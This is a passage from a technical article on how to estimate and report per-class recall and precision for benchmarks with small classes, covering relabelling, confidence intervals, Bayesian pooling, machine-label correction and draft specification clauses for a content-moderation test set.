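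Audits that check only suspicious items don't give an error rate for the whole benchmark. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) confirmed 238 wrong labels among 998 flagged items in cybersecurity benchmarks and explicitly declined to extrapolate. The number of errors found also depends on who checks. In an audit of human preferences between AI answers, *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) had three language models judge the flagged labels. One model found 191 errors, at least two agreed on 118, and all three agreed on 38.

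Content moderation is particularly difficult because people disagree about what counts as hateful. For *Digital Guardians* (2025), four trained annotators relabelled 91 German newspaper comments from a hate-speech test set. Each changed between 16 and 26 labels and could not properly judge at least 18 comments without more context. But the paper projects only 78 to 96 potentially wrong labels among all 1,592 comments, about 5% or 6%, so a single annotator's disagreement with a label is weak evidence that the label is wrong.

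Checking only a classifier's apparent mistakes creates another bias. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that two researchers reviewed 597 such cases and judged 335 of the original labels problematic. Correcting only these would raise the classifier's score, while wrong labels that matched its answers would stay in the test set.

More labels from the same process may contain the same errors. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for items that stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to get "wrong". They traced many bad labels to mechanical labelling rules and to errors copied from older benchmarks.

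### Double-labelling rare classes

Double-labelling means having at least two people label each item independently. In the 600-item benchmark, the 14 smallest classes contain only 200 items, so checking all of them is affordable. It also avoids the bias of checking only suspicious ones. A suitable procedure is:

1. For each rare class, collect every item with that label. Add items with other labels that an annotator or any of several different classifiers considered a possible member, since the class may also have lost items to wrong labels.
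2. Have two new annotators label these items separately, without seeing the original label or any classifier's answer. Let them choose "more than one class", "no class" and "not enough context" as well.
3. Have an experienced reviewer settle disagreements using the written class definitions. If several disagreements have the same cause, clarify the definition and recheck the affected items.
4. Correct the labels that have a clear answer, and set aside the items that don't. Recount every class and replace lost items before scoring any classifier.
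5. Double-label a random sample from the large classes. If 60 items contain no errors, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 5%.
6. Publish how often the annotators agreed, how many labels changed and how many items were set aside.

If two annotators each make careless mistakes on 5% of items, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only about 0.25%. But a badly written definition can mislead both, so the reviewer should look for patterns. Setting aside ambiguous posts makes the test easier than real traffic, so a moderation team should report how many it set aside.

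The original labels can also be used to measure how often people are wrong when they label alone. *amc* (2025), which describes a system for classifying astronomy papers, recommends doing this with a small set of consensus labels. Its team used about 100 examples in earlier work. A moderation team can measure the same error rate on its double-labelled classes and compare the classifier's recall with that of a single human annotator.

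## What to do with classes that stay too small

A moderation team may search for months and still have only ten examples of threats. It can publish the count with its interval, withhold the score, merge the class into a broader one, or use results from other classes to improve this class's estimate.

### Reporting, withholding or merging

Publishing the raw count, such as "6 of 10", with its Wilson interval, 31% to 83%, requires the fewest assumptions. Another team that tests the same classifier on ten more threats can add its counts to the published ones. But readers may ignore the interval and rank the classes by their percentages.

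Withholding the scores of small classes prevents such rankings. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a software package that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. The cut-off is loosely based on simulations in which false positives were hardest to control at about that size. In the 600-item benchmark, this cut-off would remove eight of the 20 classes from the table.

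Leaving out every class below a fixed cut-off would also hide failures that are clear even with ten items. If a classifier catches two threats out of ten, the Wilson interval for its detection rate is 6% to 51%, so it very probably misses about half of all threats or more. A fixed cut-off also gives developers a reason to keep a class small when its results would embarrass them. A better rule is to leave out a small class's percentage and rank but still publish the count, such as "two out of ten".

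Merging small classes gives a larger sample, but it measures recall on the combined class instead of on each original class. If a classifier has a recall of 50% on threats and 95% on three other classes of the same size, the merged recall is about 84%. With 34 correct out of 40, the Wilson interval is 71% to 93%, which doesn't show that recall on threats is low.

The score for a merged class also depends on whether evaluators count confusions between its original classes as errors. Suppose the classifier labels six of ten threats correctly and puts three others in "harassment". If the parent category covers both classes and evaluators accept either label, recall on these posts is 90% instead of 60%. Accepting either label is reasonable if moderators handle both kinds of post the same way, but not if they report only threats to the police.

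Evaluators should choose the parent categories before they see any scores. Eight classes can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways, and someone who chooses after seeing the scores can pick the split that best hides a weak class.

### Partial pooling with a beta-binomial model

If most classes in a benchmark score about 90%, a score of six out of ten in one small class is probably partly bad luck. Partial pooling accounts for this by moving each class's score towards the average, with the scores of small classes moving furthest.

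The beta-binomial model describes the benchmark in two stages. Each class's true recall p_k comes from a Beta distribution that all classes share, and the number of correct answers x_k then depends on p_k and the class count:

p_k ~ Beta(α, β),

x_k ~ Binomial(n_k, p_k).

The shared distribution is the prior. Its mean is μ = α/(α + β), and its weight is m = α + β, which works like a number of imaginary items. A prior worth 20 items at 90% has α = 18 and β = 2. For the class that scored six out of ten, the calculation is:

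1. Start with the prior's 18 correct answers and 2 wrong ones.
2. Add the class's own 6 correct answers and 4 wrong ones, which gives 24 and 6.
3. Divide 24 by 30. The pooled estimate is 80%.
4. Take the middle 95% of Beta(24, 6) as the credible interval, which is 64% to 92%.

The estimate is a weighted average of the class's score and the prior mean:

estimate = [n_k/(n_k + m)] × score + [m/(n_k + m)] × μ.

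The table applies this prior to a score of 60% at each class count in the 600-item benchmark.

| Class count | Weight of the class's own score | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 80% |
| 20 | 50% | 75% |
| 40 | 67% | 70% |
| 120 | 86% | 64% |

### Learning the prior from the other classes

Evaluators can estimate the prior from the benchmark itself. The more the true recalls vary between classes, the less one class reveals about another, and the smaller m should be. If the true recalls have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of τ,

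m = μ(1 − μ)/τ² − 1.

If the scores in the 600-item benchmark have a standard deviation of 10 points, subtracting the chance variation leaves a true standard deviation of 6.7 points. With a mean score of 90%, this gives a prior equivalent to about 19 items.

A more exact method is to calculate how probable the observed counts are under each possible prior. For one class, the probability is

P(x_k) = C(n_k, x_k) × B(x_k + α, n_k − x_k + β)/B(α, β),

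where B is the beta function, which statistical software provides. Evaluators multiply these probabilities over all classes and choose the α and β that make the product largest. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, use this method to estimate how reliably a language model solves a set of questions from a few attempts at each. Their results also show when pooling is unnecessary. It was more accurate for predicting success over more attempts than they had observed, but they recommend direct estimates once there are enough attempts.

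Twenty classes give only a rough estimate of the prior. If the observed standard deviation were 8 points instead of 10, the prior would be worth about 96 items, and the class with six out of ten would get an estimate of 87%. If it were 12 points, the prior would be worth 9 items and the estimate would be 74%. Chance could easily change the standard deviation by that much. A fully Bayesian model accounts for this uncertainty by giving μ and m priors and averaging over their plausible values.

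### Class and item effects

The beta-binomial model treats all classes as alike before the test. A regression can use what evaluators already know about them, such as how many training examples each class had. Because recall can't go below 0% or above 100%, the regression predicts its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no limits:

logit(p_k) = b₀ + b₁z_k + u_k.

Here z_k is the known property of the class, and u_k is the remaining difference between that class and others like it. The model assumes that the u_k come from a normal distribution with mean zero and estimates the distribution's spread from the data. The estimate for each class then moves towards the prediction for classes of its kind instead of the overall average.

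With results from several classifiers, evaluators can add an effect for each classifier and one for each item:

logit(probability that classifier j gets item i right) = a_j + u_k + w_jk + v_i,

where a_j is the classifier's general ability, w_jk its particular strength or weakness in class k, and v_i how easy the item is. Without the item effects, the model would treat 20 classifiers' answers on ten threats as 200 independent results. Statisticians call this a generalized linear mixed model.

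### Evidence from language-model benchmarks

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) provide a framework and software for such models, developed at the UK AI Security Institute. They recommend it especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. In one example, they tested the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and estimated its performance at 47% for coding (interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (interval 83% to 85%). Their estimate of overall performance was halfway between the two. A simple average over all questions would be dominated by the more numerous reasoning questions, a problem that a macro average would also fix.

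Another example used 11,650 results from GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task. Models usually succeeded in all their attempts at a task or in none. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success probability, fitted the results better than an ordinary binomial model. The examples show how to build the statistical models, but they are little evidence that pooling works for a class of ten, because they contain thousands of results and have no known true accuracy for comparison.

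Small classes also make it unsafe to conclude, as Luettgau and colleagues do, that two models perform equally well if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. By that rule, a model with 108 correct out of 120 and a model with nine out of ten would have equal recall, because the first model's interval, 83–94%, lies inside the second's, 59–98%. But the second model's true recall could be 60%. An equivalence test with a margin set in advance avoids this mistake.

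Keller and colleagues tested generalized linear mixed models in simulations and on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of the work, the mixed models gave accuracy estimates similar to simple averages but narrower intervals for performance on new questions. The mixed models also require more assumptions, and evaluators can check only some of them.

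The statistical models also separate differences between questions from variation in repeated answers to the same question. The language models scored about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading tables and one about judging logical arguments. Their answers to the same question varied more in the logic task, so repeated runs would help more there, while the table task had larger differences between questions and would benefit more from new ones. But the narrower intervals are for accuracy on a whole benchmark, so the study doesn't show how accurate pooled estimates are for individual small classes.

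Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*. They ran four language models on 12 multiple-choice datasets, each divided into subgroups by topic or task. They then drew small samples from each dataset 1,000 times, each time estimating accuracy in every subgroup and comparing the estimates with accuracy on the full data.

Their method first predicts each subgroup's accuracy with a regression. The predictors include which model and task it is, the model's confidence in its answers, and a numerical summary of the text. It then combines the prediction with the subgroup's own score:

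estimate = [A/(A + σ²)] × score + [σ²/(A + σ²)] × prediction.

σ² is the chance variance of the score, and A is the variance of the true accuracies around the predictions. On average, the mean squared error was 30% lower than for the raw scores and 20% lower than for the regression alone. The 95% intervals were 20% narrower than those for the raw scores, and their coverage was usually at least 90%.

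In another experiment, every subgroup had the same number of items. The next table shows the mean squared error for the median dataset, divided by that of the raw scores. The last column can be calculated from the pooled error because the squared error of a raw score is inversely proportional to the number of items.

| Items per subgroup | Regression alone | Pooled estimate | Items that would make a raw score equally accurate |
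|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 81% | 12 |
| 20 | 103% | 84% | 24 |
| 50 | 152% | 86% | 58 |

Pooling therefore helped a subgroup of ten about as much as two extra items would have. The gain depends on how similar the classes are. If the 600-item benchmark fits a prior worth 20 items, pooling would reduce the squared error for a class of ten by two-thirds. In a test of image captions, Fogliato and colleagues found a reduction of 80%. On text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, where most subgroups were large, pooling increased the error from 0.0010 to 0.0016. Pooling also did worse than the regression alone on two datasets with fewer than ten subgroups, perhaps because that was too few to estimate A.

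The formula doesn't adjust perfect scores in tiny classes, because the usual estimate of σ², p̂(1 − p̂)/n, is zero for them. A class with ten correct out of ten would stay at 100%, while the beta-binomial model with the prior worth 20 items gives 93%.

Clinical researchers use similar methods for small subgroups of patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites evidence, from repeated identical trials, that pooled estimates can predict treatment effects better than separate ones.

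### When a rare class really is worse

The main objection to pooling is that it makes a truly bad class look better. Suppose the classifier catches only half of all threats. With ten threats and the prior worth 20 items at 90%, the pooled estimate is 77% on average. Even if the classifier misses all ten, the estimate is 18/30, or 60%.

The intervals are misleading too. The 95% credible interval includes the true recall of 50% only if the classifier catches two threats or fewer, which happens in 5.5% of samples. This is because the prior probability that any one class has a recall below 50% is only about one in 26,000. If the true recalls follow the prior, the intervals are right 95% of the time on average over all classes, but that average doesn't guarantee the same rate for threats, even if they are the class a team mainly cares about.

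Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces the average error over all subgroups, which is the wrong goal for someone interested in only a few of them, and that their intervals guarantee only average coverage. They also warn that using the estimates in hypothesis tests can lead to unsupported conclusions.

Pooling is riskier in content moderation because rare classes may have few training examples as well as few test examples. The classifier could then perform worst on the classes whose estimates depend most on the common ones, and missing a threat may do far more harm than missing spam.

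One option is to add class-level predictors. If classes with few training examples have a recall of about 75%, a prior worth 20 items at 75% changes an observed recall of six out of ten to an estimate of 70%. This is enough if several rare classes follow the same pattern and the benchmark has enough classes to detect it. It doesn't help if the threats class is difficult for a reason of its own, such as coded language. Good predictors may also be hard to find. When Fogliato and colleagues removed groups of predictors one at a time, the model's identity and confidence scores mattered most, while text summaries and task features made little difference.

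Evaluators could also use a wider prior that allows for exceptional classes. For example, they could assume a 90% chance that a class follows the usual prior and a 10% chance that its recall could be anything from 0% to 100%. The table compares the two priors for a class with ten examples.

| Correct answers | Wilson interval | Usual prior | Prior that allows exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72 to 100% | 93% | 93% |
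| 9 | 60 to 98% | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 31 to 83% | 80% | 74% |
| 2 | 6 to 51% | 67% | 25% |
| 0 | 0 to 28% | 60% | 8% |

The wider prior corrects the estimate for a class that fails badly, but it still raises a class with six out of ten correct to 74%. It is enough when evaluators need to detect classes that fail badly and can tolerate errors in borderline cases. Evaluators have to choose the 10% themselves, because 20 classes are too few to show how often exceptions occur. Tironi and colleagues used the data to decide whether to combine several Beta distributions, and with five attempts at each of 3,600 science questions, their criterion always selected a single distribution.

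Software defaults and example settings also need checking. In the *HiBayES* example with coding and reasoning questions, the prior gives a 95% probability that the standard deviation between domains is below 0.2 on the logit scale. At a recall of 90%, a difference of 0.2 on that scale is less than 2 percentage points. The example had thousands of questions, which easily outweighed this assumption, but ten threats would not be enough to outweigh it.

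Evaluators can also publish the raw and pooled figures together, for example "6 of 10 correct (31–83%); pooled estimate 80% (64–92%), using a prior worth 20 items at 90%". This is enough for a general overview, because readers can see how much of the estimate comes from other classes. If the score decides whether a classifier is deployed, the rules must also specify which figure counts. For a class where failure is dangerous, that figure should be the raw result with its interval. Pooled estimates are more useful for summarizing all classes or planning where to collect more items.

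### Adding machine-labelled items

A team with many unlabelled posts but little money for annotators could have a language model label them, but treating these labels as correct is risky. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced a method for correcting such labels, tested uncorrected ones in several applications and reports that the resulting interval missed the true value every time.

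The method is easiest to explain for precision. Suppose the classifier has flagged 1,050 posts as threats. Annotators check a random 50 of them, and a language model checks all 1,050.

1. Calculate the share that the language model considers threats among the 1,000 posts that only it checked. Suppose this is 85%.
2. Compare the two sets of labels for the other 50. Suppose the annotators find 42 threats (84%) and the language model finds 45 (90%), so the model's figure is 6 points too high.
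3. Subtract the 6 points from 85%. The estimated precision is 79%.

With Y for a human label, f for a machine label, n for the number of human-labelled items and N for the number of others, the estimate is

mean of f over the N items + mean of (Y − f) over the n items,

and its variance is Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n. More machine labels reduce only the first term. The second depends on how well the machine labels match the human ones and on the number of human labels.

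If the machine labels are poor, the result can be worse than using the human labels alone. A later version, PPI++, therefore multiplies the machine labels by a weight λ, which it estimates from the data. A weight of zero ignores them. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that with the best weight and very many machine labels, the required number of human labels falls to about

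1 − ρ²

of the original number, where ρ is the correlation between human and machine labels. A correlation of 0.71 therefore halves it.

Even an accurate language model's labels may correlate only moderately with human labels. Suppose the classifier's precision is 80%, and the language model recognizes 95% of true threats and 80% of false alarms. It is right about 92% of posts, but the squared correlation, ρ², is only 0.56. With 1,000 machine labels added, the 50 human labels have an effective sample size of about 108. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses effective sample size to measure the gain.

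The gain is smaller for a very good classifier. At 90% precision, the same language model has a ρ² of 0.46. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a related correction has its greatest advantage when the true value is near 50%. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows that if the language model is no more accurate than the system it judges, such methods can at most halve the number of human labels needed. Arawjo considers machine labels worthwhile when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2.

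These gains shrink further when there are only ten human labels, because the same ten have to reveal both the precision and the quality of the machine labels. *PPI++* (2023) describes its weighting as "essentially never worse" than using human labels alone, but Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, prove that this can fail in small samples. For normally distributed data, the weighted method helps only if the correlation exceeds

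1/√(n − 2).

With ten labels, the correlation threshold is 0.35. Estimating λ on one half of the labels and applying it to the other half avoids bias but raises the threshold to 0.58. At a correlation of 0.75, the formulas of Mani and colleagues give ten human labels an effective sample size of about 16, or 12 with the split, while the simple rule gives 23. These figures are approximate because labels that are either right or wrong aren't normally distributed.

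Mani and colleagues also tested the method on real data from AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures. The machine labels had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ones. The split version needed about 20 human labels to be more accurate than those labels alone. The version without a split needed about 10, but with 20 labels its 95% intervals covered the true value only 87% of the time.

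Perfect scores cause another problem. If annotators confirm all ten posts that they check, the estimated correlation is zero, so PPI++ gives the machine labels no weight and reports a precision of 100% with a standard error of zero, like the Wald interval. The original method also fails if the language model agrees with the annotators on all ten posts, because it then makes no correction. A language model that is right 92% of the time agrees on all ten in 43% of samples. The evalstats package therefore requires at least 15 human labels for these methods too.

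Recall is even harder to measure, because someone first has to find the threats among all posts. Threats are so rare that most of the posts a language model labels as threats may be false alarms, and a small random sample of human-labelled posts would contain too few threats to correct for this. The team could estimate the language model's errors from other classes, but only by assuming that the model makes the same kinds of mistakes with threats as with spam, which carries the same risk as pooling the scores.

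## Writing the requirements into a benchmark specification

A benchmark specification defines what the test set contains, how evaluators score a classifier and which claims they may publish. Official documents already contain some of the rules needed for small classes, but the most precise rules come from medical testing rather than AI.

### Official guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews laboratory tests that check one sample for many pathogens. Its nonbinding guidance for tests with 20 or more targets, *Highly Multiplexed Microbiological/Medical Countermeasure In Vitro Nucleic Acid Based Diagnostic Devices* (2014), recommends that manufacturers use at least 50 positive specimens for each organism and report each pathogen separately, with a 95% interval. The main measure is the share of positive specimens that the test detects, which corresponds to per-class recall.

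The guidance combines this minimum count with a minimum recall. In its example for respiratory infections, a test has to detect at least 90% of the positive specimens for each pathogen, and the lower limit of the interval has to be above 80%. A test that detects 54 of 60 specimens fails because its lower limit is 79.9%, while one that detects 55 of 61 passes with a lower limit of 80.2%. With only the minimum of 50 specimens, a test would need to detect 46, or 92%. With 61 specimens, a test with a true recall of 95% passes 97% of the time, but one with a true recall of 90% passes only 59% of the time.

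The FDA sets separate conditions for false alarms. It recommends testing 1,500 patients with symptoms and comparing at least 100 results per pathogen with an established method. For the most dangerous pathogens, specificity should reach 99.9%, with a lower confidence limit above 99%. By the Wilson formula, meeting that limit requires at least 381 negative specimens with no false alarms.

For pathogens that are too rare or dangerous to collect, manufacturers can add cultured organisms to negative specimens. For pathogens that could serve as weapons, half of these mock specimens should contain the lowest concentration that the test reliably detects, so that not all of them are easy to detect. The FDA's *Class II Special Controls Guideline* (2015), which covers tests of stool samples, requires manufacturers to analyse mock specimens separately from real ones. It also requires each newly collected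 specimen to come from a different patient. Similarly, a moderation benchmark could analyse synthetic posts separately from real ones and include only one newly collected post per user.

Guidance on AI evaluation is less specific about classes. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The document recommends using power analysis to choose the number of test items where possible, and reporting standard errors or intervals. It sets no minimum for individual classes and doesn't cover how to build a benchmark or interpret results.

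One of the document's recommendations could make small classes even smaller. It advises evaluators to adjust prompts or settings on separate items, typically keeping 20% to 30% of the items for the final test. This prevents them from tuning a model to the test, but 30% of the 600-item benchmark is only 180 items. The two largest classes would have 36 items each, and the smallest would have three. Only those two would still have the 14 items needed to show that recall exceeds 80%. The document calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and a benchmark with small classes needs tuning items in addition to its test items.

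NIST has two relevant drafts. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) announced the first, NIST AI 800-2, in January and invited comments until 31 March. The International Network still cited the draft in July. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft distinguishes variation in a model's answers from variation in the choice of test items, and recommends that evaluators consider publishing results for individual items. If those results include each item's true class, readers can calculate the per-class intervals. The Princeton researchers also want evaluators to report worst-case results, because an average can hide rare but severe failures.

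The second draft, NIST AI 200-2, appeared in August. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method that organizations can use to design assessments for their own objectives. An organization that cares about rare classes could make per-class claims one of those objectives.

ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022) is the international specification closest to the subject. It covers McNemar's test, the Bonferroni correction and the false discovery rate. Its clause on test data requires evaluators to test all the classifiers they compare on the same items, none of which may overlap with the training data, but sets no minimum number of items per class. It also recommends avoiding sampling bias unless there is a specific reason for it, so a benchmark that oversamples rare classes should state its reason. A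 successor, ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), became a registered draft in May 2026.

### Minimum count, maximum width or floor

For each class, a specification can require a minimum number of items, a maximum confidence interval width, or a minimum value for the interval's lower limit. These rules often lead to different decisions about the same class. The table applies all three to invented results, requiring at least 50 items, a 95% Wilson interval no wider than 20 points, and a lower limit above 80%.

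| Correct answers | Wilson interval | At least 50 items | At most 20 points wide | Lower limit above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 84 to 100% | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 36 of 40 | 77 to 96% | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| 30 of 50 | 46 to 72% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 55 of 61 | 80.2 to 95.4% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 60 of 120 | 41 to 59% | Passes | Passes | Fails |

A minimum count is the only one of the three that designers can check before they test a classifier. It also treats all classifiers alike, which matters for a public benchmark. But it allows a class with a poor or imprecise score to pass, so evaluators still have to publish the interval.

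If a specification sets a maximum interval width, the number of items needed to meet it depends on the score. A 20-point interval requires 16 items if the classifier gets everything right and 93 if it gets half of them right. The rule is particularly misleading as a condition for publishing a score. In a class of 20 items, only a perfect score or a score of zero would meet the 20-point limit. In a class of 40, a score of 36 would meet it, but a score of 35 would not. If a classifier's true recall on that class were 80%, evaluators would publish its score in about 8% of tests, and the published score would always be 90% or higher.

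Interval width is still useful for planning. Designers can choose the lowest recall they consider plausible, calculate how many items give an acceptably narrow interval at that recall, and specify that number as the minimum count.

A floor limits the risk of approving a bad classifier no matter how few examples a class has, but it also needs a minimum number of examples per class, because most good classifiers fail the floor when a class is small.

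The best combination depends on the purpose:

- For a public benchmark that compares many classifiers, require a minimum count and publish the interval for every class, whatever its width.
- For estimating how many threats a moderation team will miss, derive the minimum count from the margin of error that the team can accept.
- For approving a classifier for use, require a floor and a minimum count based on the chance that a good classifier passes.
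- For finding weak classes, flag any class whose upper limit is below the floor, even if it has too few items for other claims. Two correct answers out of ten are enough to flag a class if the floor is 80%.

### Model clauses

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) follows the ISO and IEC conventions of using "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for a permission. If a specification uses "should" for reporting intervals, evaluators can leave them out and still conform. The following clauses therefore use "shall" for anything that a claim depends on.

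The first clause defines the claim:

> For each class, the specification shall state which claim the results may support, whether that claim concerns recall or precision, and which population of items it applies to.

Evaluators can't choose a minimum sample size per class until the specification states what the benchmark is meant to claim, because showing that recall is above a floor requires a different number of examples than estimating it within a margin of error. Naming the population the claim covers also prevents evaluators from presenting a score on synthetic posts as recall on a platform.

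The second clause sets the minimum:

> Each class about which the benchmark makes a claim shall have at least N independent items in the final test set. Designers shall count these items after splitting the data, removing duplicates and correcting labels. Items from the same source count as one unless an earlier test has measured how strongly their results are related.

The claim the benchmark is meant to support determines N, the minimum sample size per class. Counting only one item per source is cautious, and the last part of the clause lets designers use the effective sample size instead when they know it.

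A clause on intervals has to name the method:

> For each class, evaluators shall publish the number of correct answers, the number of test items and a two-sided 95% Wilson interval for recall. To claim that recall meets a stated minimum, they shall use a one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower limit.

The FDA's guidance gives no formula beside its example, but the confidence limits match the Wilson interval. With a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, the lower limit for 55 of 61 is 79.8%, so the same result would fail. Evaluators who can choose the interval method after the test can therefore decide whether a borderline classifier passes.

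The correction should cover the claims that evaluators are allowed to make, rather than every row in a table:

> The specification shall list the classes for which evaluators may make a floor claim. Evaluators shall divide a total error rate of 5% equally among these claims. In tables of ordinary intervals, they shall state that the 95% level applies to each class separately.

If only six of 20 classes are large enough for a floor claim, each test can have an error rate of 0.83% instead of 0.25%. This makes the tests less strict without weakening the overall guarantee, but only if designers choose the six classes before they see any results.

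For classes below the minimum, a specification needs a rule that neither hides them nor exaggerates what their scores show:

> For a class below the minimum, evaluators shall publish the number of correct answers and the interval, but no rank or floor claim. The class shall remain in the macro average. Designers shall fix any merging of classes before they run a classifier on the test set.

Evaluators may add a pooled estimate, but it shouldn't replace the raw result. Keeping small classes in the macro average increases its standard error.

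The weighting clause deals with an artificial mix of classes:

> The specification shall give each class's share of the test set and its prevalence in the intended population, if known. Evaluators shall weight the results to match these prevalences before they report precision, F1 or overall accuracy for that population.

If the prevalence is unknown, evaluators should describe any precision figures as applying only to the test set.

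Label checks must not depend on the answers of the classifier under test:

> At least two annotators shall independently label every item in the small classes and a random sample of items from the other classes, without seeing any classifier's predictions. Designers shall correct the labels and recount the items in each class before scoring.

Similarly, if a laboratory checks a specimen with the established method only because the new test was positive, FDA guidance excludes that result from the calculation of accuracy because including it would introduce bias. Manufacturers report such results in a separate table, and benchmark designers could do the same with labels they checked only after a classifier disagreed.

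The last clause gives readers the information they need to check the others:

> The benchmark shall be published with a table of each class's number of items, number of independent sources and collection method, and the number of labels annotators changed or items they set aside. Any change to the classes or counts shall require a new version number.

A version number prevents readers from comparing scores on different sets of classes as if they came from the same test. The International Network recommends numbering versions consistently and changing the main number when an evaluation's design changes significantly.

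### How a clause can fail

A minimum count doesn't work if it applies to the wrong set of items. *Protein Fold Classification at Scale* (Chen, Manolache and colleagues, 2026) introduces TEDBench, a benchmark for classifying protein structures into 965 classes by shape. To make evaluation more reliable, the researchers merged classes with fewer than ten samples into broader ones. The merging follows an existing hierarchy of protein shapes and depends only on the counts, so it can't favour a particular model.

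But the minimum of ten applies to the whole dataset, and only 10% of samples go into the test set. Because the split preserves class proportions, a class with ten samples has about one test item. With one item, recall can only be 0% or 100%, and the Wilson interval for one correct answer out of one is 21% to 100%. The benchmark would need a minimum of about 100 samples per class, or a larger test share for small classes, to have ten test items in the smallest class.

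The problem is easy to miss because the test set has 46,218 structures, an average of 48 per class. It affects macro F1, which weights every class equally. Two of the models that Chen and colleagues tested have the same overall accuracy, 80.31%, but macro F1 scores of 74.56% and 73.48%. Each class contributes up to 0.1 points to the average, so about ten classes with one test item each could produce the whole gap if one model classified those items correctly, with no false alarms for those classes, and the other misclassified them. The gap may well have other causes, but the results table gives no intervals to help readers judge it.

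Near-duplicates can also meet a minimum without adding information. Suppose a team has ten threats and writes five paraphrases of each, making 60 items. A perfect score on 60 independent items would show that recall exceeds 95%. But if the classifier treats each paraphrase like the original, the score shows only that recall exceeds 74%. A classifier with a true recall of 80% would then get all 60 items right 11% of the time. Searching for identical text won't find paraphrases, so designers also have to record where each item came from.

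Dropping hard classes raises the average without improving the classifier. If recall is 90% in the 12 largest classes of the 600-item benchmark and 60% in the eight smallest, the macro average is 78%. Removing the eight smallest for having too few items raises it to 90%. The clause on small classes prevents this by keeping them in the average. If designers remove a class for another reason, such as an unclear definition, the new version should name the class and give the reason.

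Merging classes after seeing the results can hide a complete failure on one of them. Suppose a classifier gets 114 of 120 harassing posts right but misses all ten threats. A merged class of "harassment and threats" would have 114 correct answers out of 130, with a Wilson interval from 80.9% to 92.3%, so the classifier would pass a floor of 80% without recognizing any threats. A minimum count makes such merging more tempting because it gives evaluators an apparently neutral reason to combine a small class with a large one.

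To prevent this, designers can publish a dated list of permitted claims and any merged classes before they test a classifier. This is called preregistration, and the International Network describes it as best practice in AI evaluation. Preregistration doesn't guarantee that a merged class is sensible, so evaluators should also publish the counts for the original classes.

### A specification for the 600-item benchmark

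The following specification assumes that the benchmark's 600 posts are independent and have the same mix of classes as the platform.

1. The claims concern recall on posts from this platform during the period in which the designers collected the test set. Each of the six largest classes may carry one floor claim, as listed in the table below.
2. Each user contributes at most one post to a class. Designers count posts after removing duplicates and correcting labels. Posts for tuning come from outside the 600.
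3. Evaluators publish the number of correct answers, the class count and the 95% Wilson interval for all 20 classes.
4. The six floor claims share a total error rate of 5%. Each uses a one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit with an error rate of 0.83%.
5. The 14 smallest classes carry no floor claim. The eight with ten posts also have no percentage or rank. All 20 classes remain in the macro average, and evaluators may not merge any of them.
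6. Overall accuracy and precision need no weights while the mix of classes matches the platform. If the mix changes, evaluators weight the results to prevalence.
7. Two annotators label all 200 posts in the 14 smallest classes and a random 60 from the other six, without seeing any classifier's answers. A third person settles disagreements, and designers replace lost posts before testing.
8. The benchmark publishes the counts, sources, label changes and version number.

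The next table lists the permitted claims. The last column shows how often a classifier with a true recall of 97% would pass in one class.

| Class count | Number of classes | Permitted claim | Correct answers required | Chance of passing at 97% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2 | Recall is above 90% | 116 | 71% |
| 40 | 4 | Recall is above 80% | 38 | 88% |
| 20 | 6 | Percentage and interval only | None | Not applicable |
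| 10 | 8 | Number correct and interval only | None | Not applicable |

Even if the true recall in all six large classes were exactly at the floor, the chance of making at least one false claim would be about 4%. Adding the six classes of 20 to the list of floor claims would do more harm than good. Each of the 12 tests would have to be stricter, so a classifier could miss only one post in a class of 40, instead of two, and still pass. A perfect score in a class of 20 would still show only that recall exceeds 76%.

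Evaluators may also claim that one classifier is better than another on either of the two largest classes. They should plan both comparisons in advance, use McNemar's test and apply Holm's correction for the two tests. The other 18 classes are too small for reliable comparisons, except when the difference is very large.

A revised version could allow a claim of recall above 80% for every class. With 20 such claims instead of six, the error rate allowed for each falls to 0.25%. A class then needs at least 27 posts for even a perfect score to support the claim. The table compares three ways to reach 27 posts.

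| Minimum class count | New posts needed | Total posts | Correct answers required in the smallest classes | Chance of passing at 97% recall |
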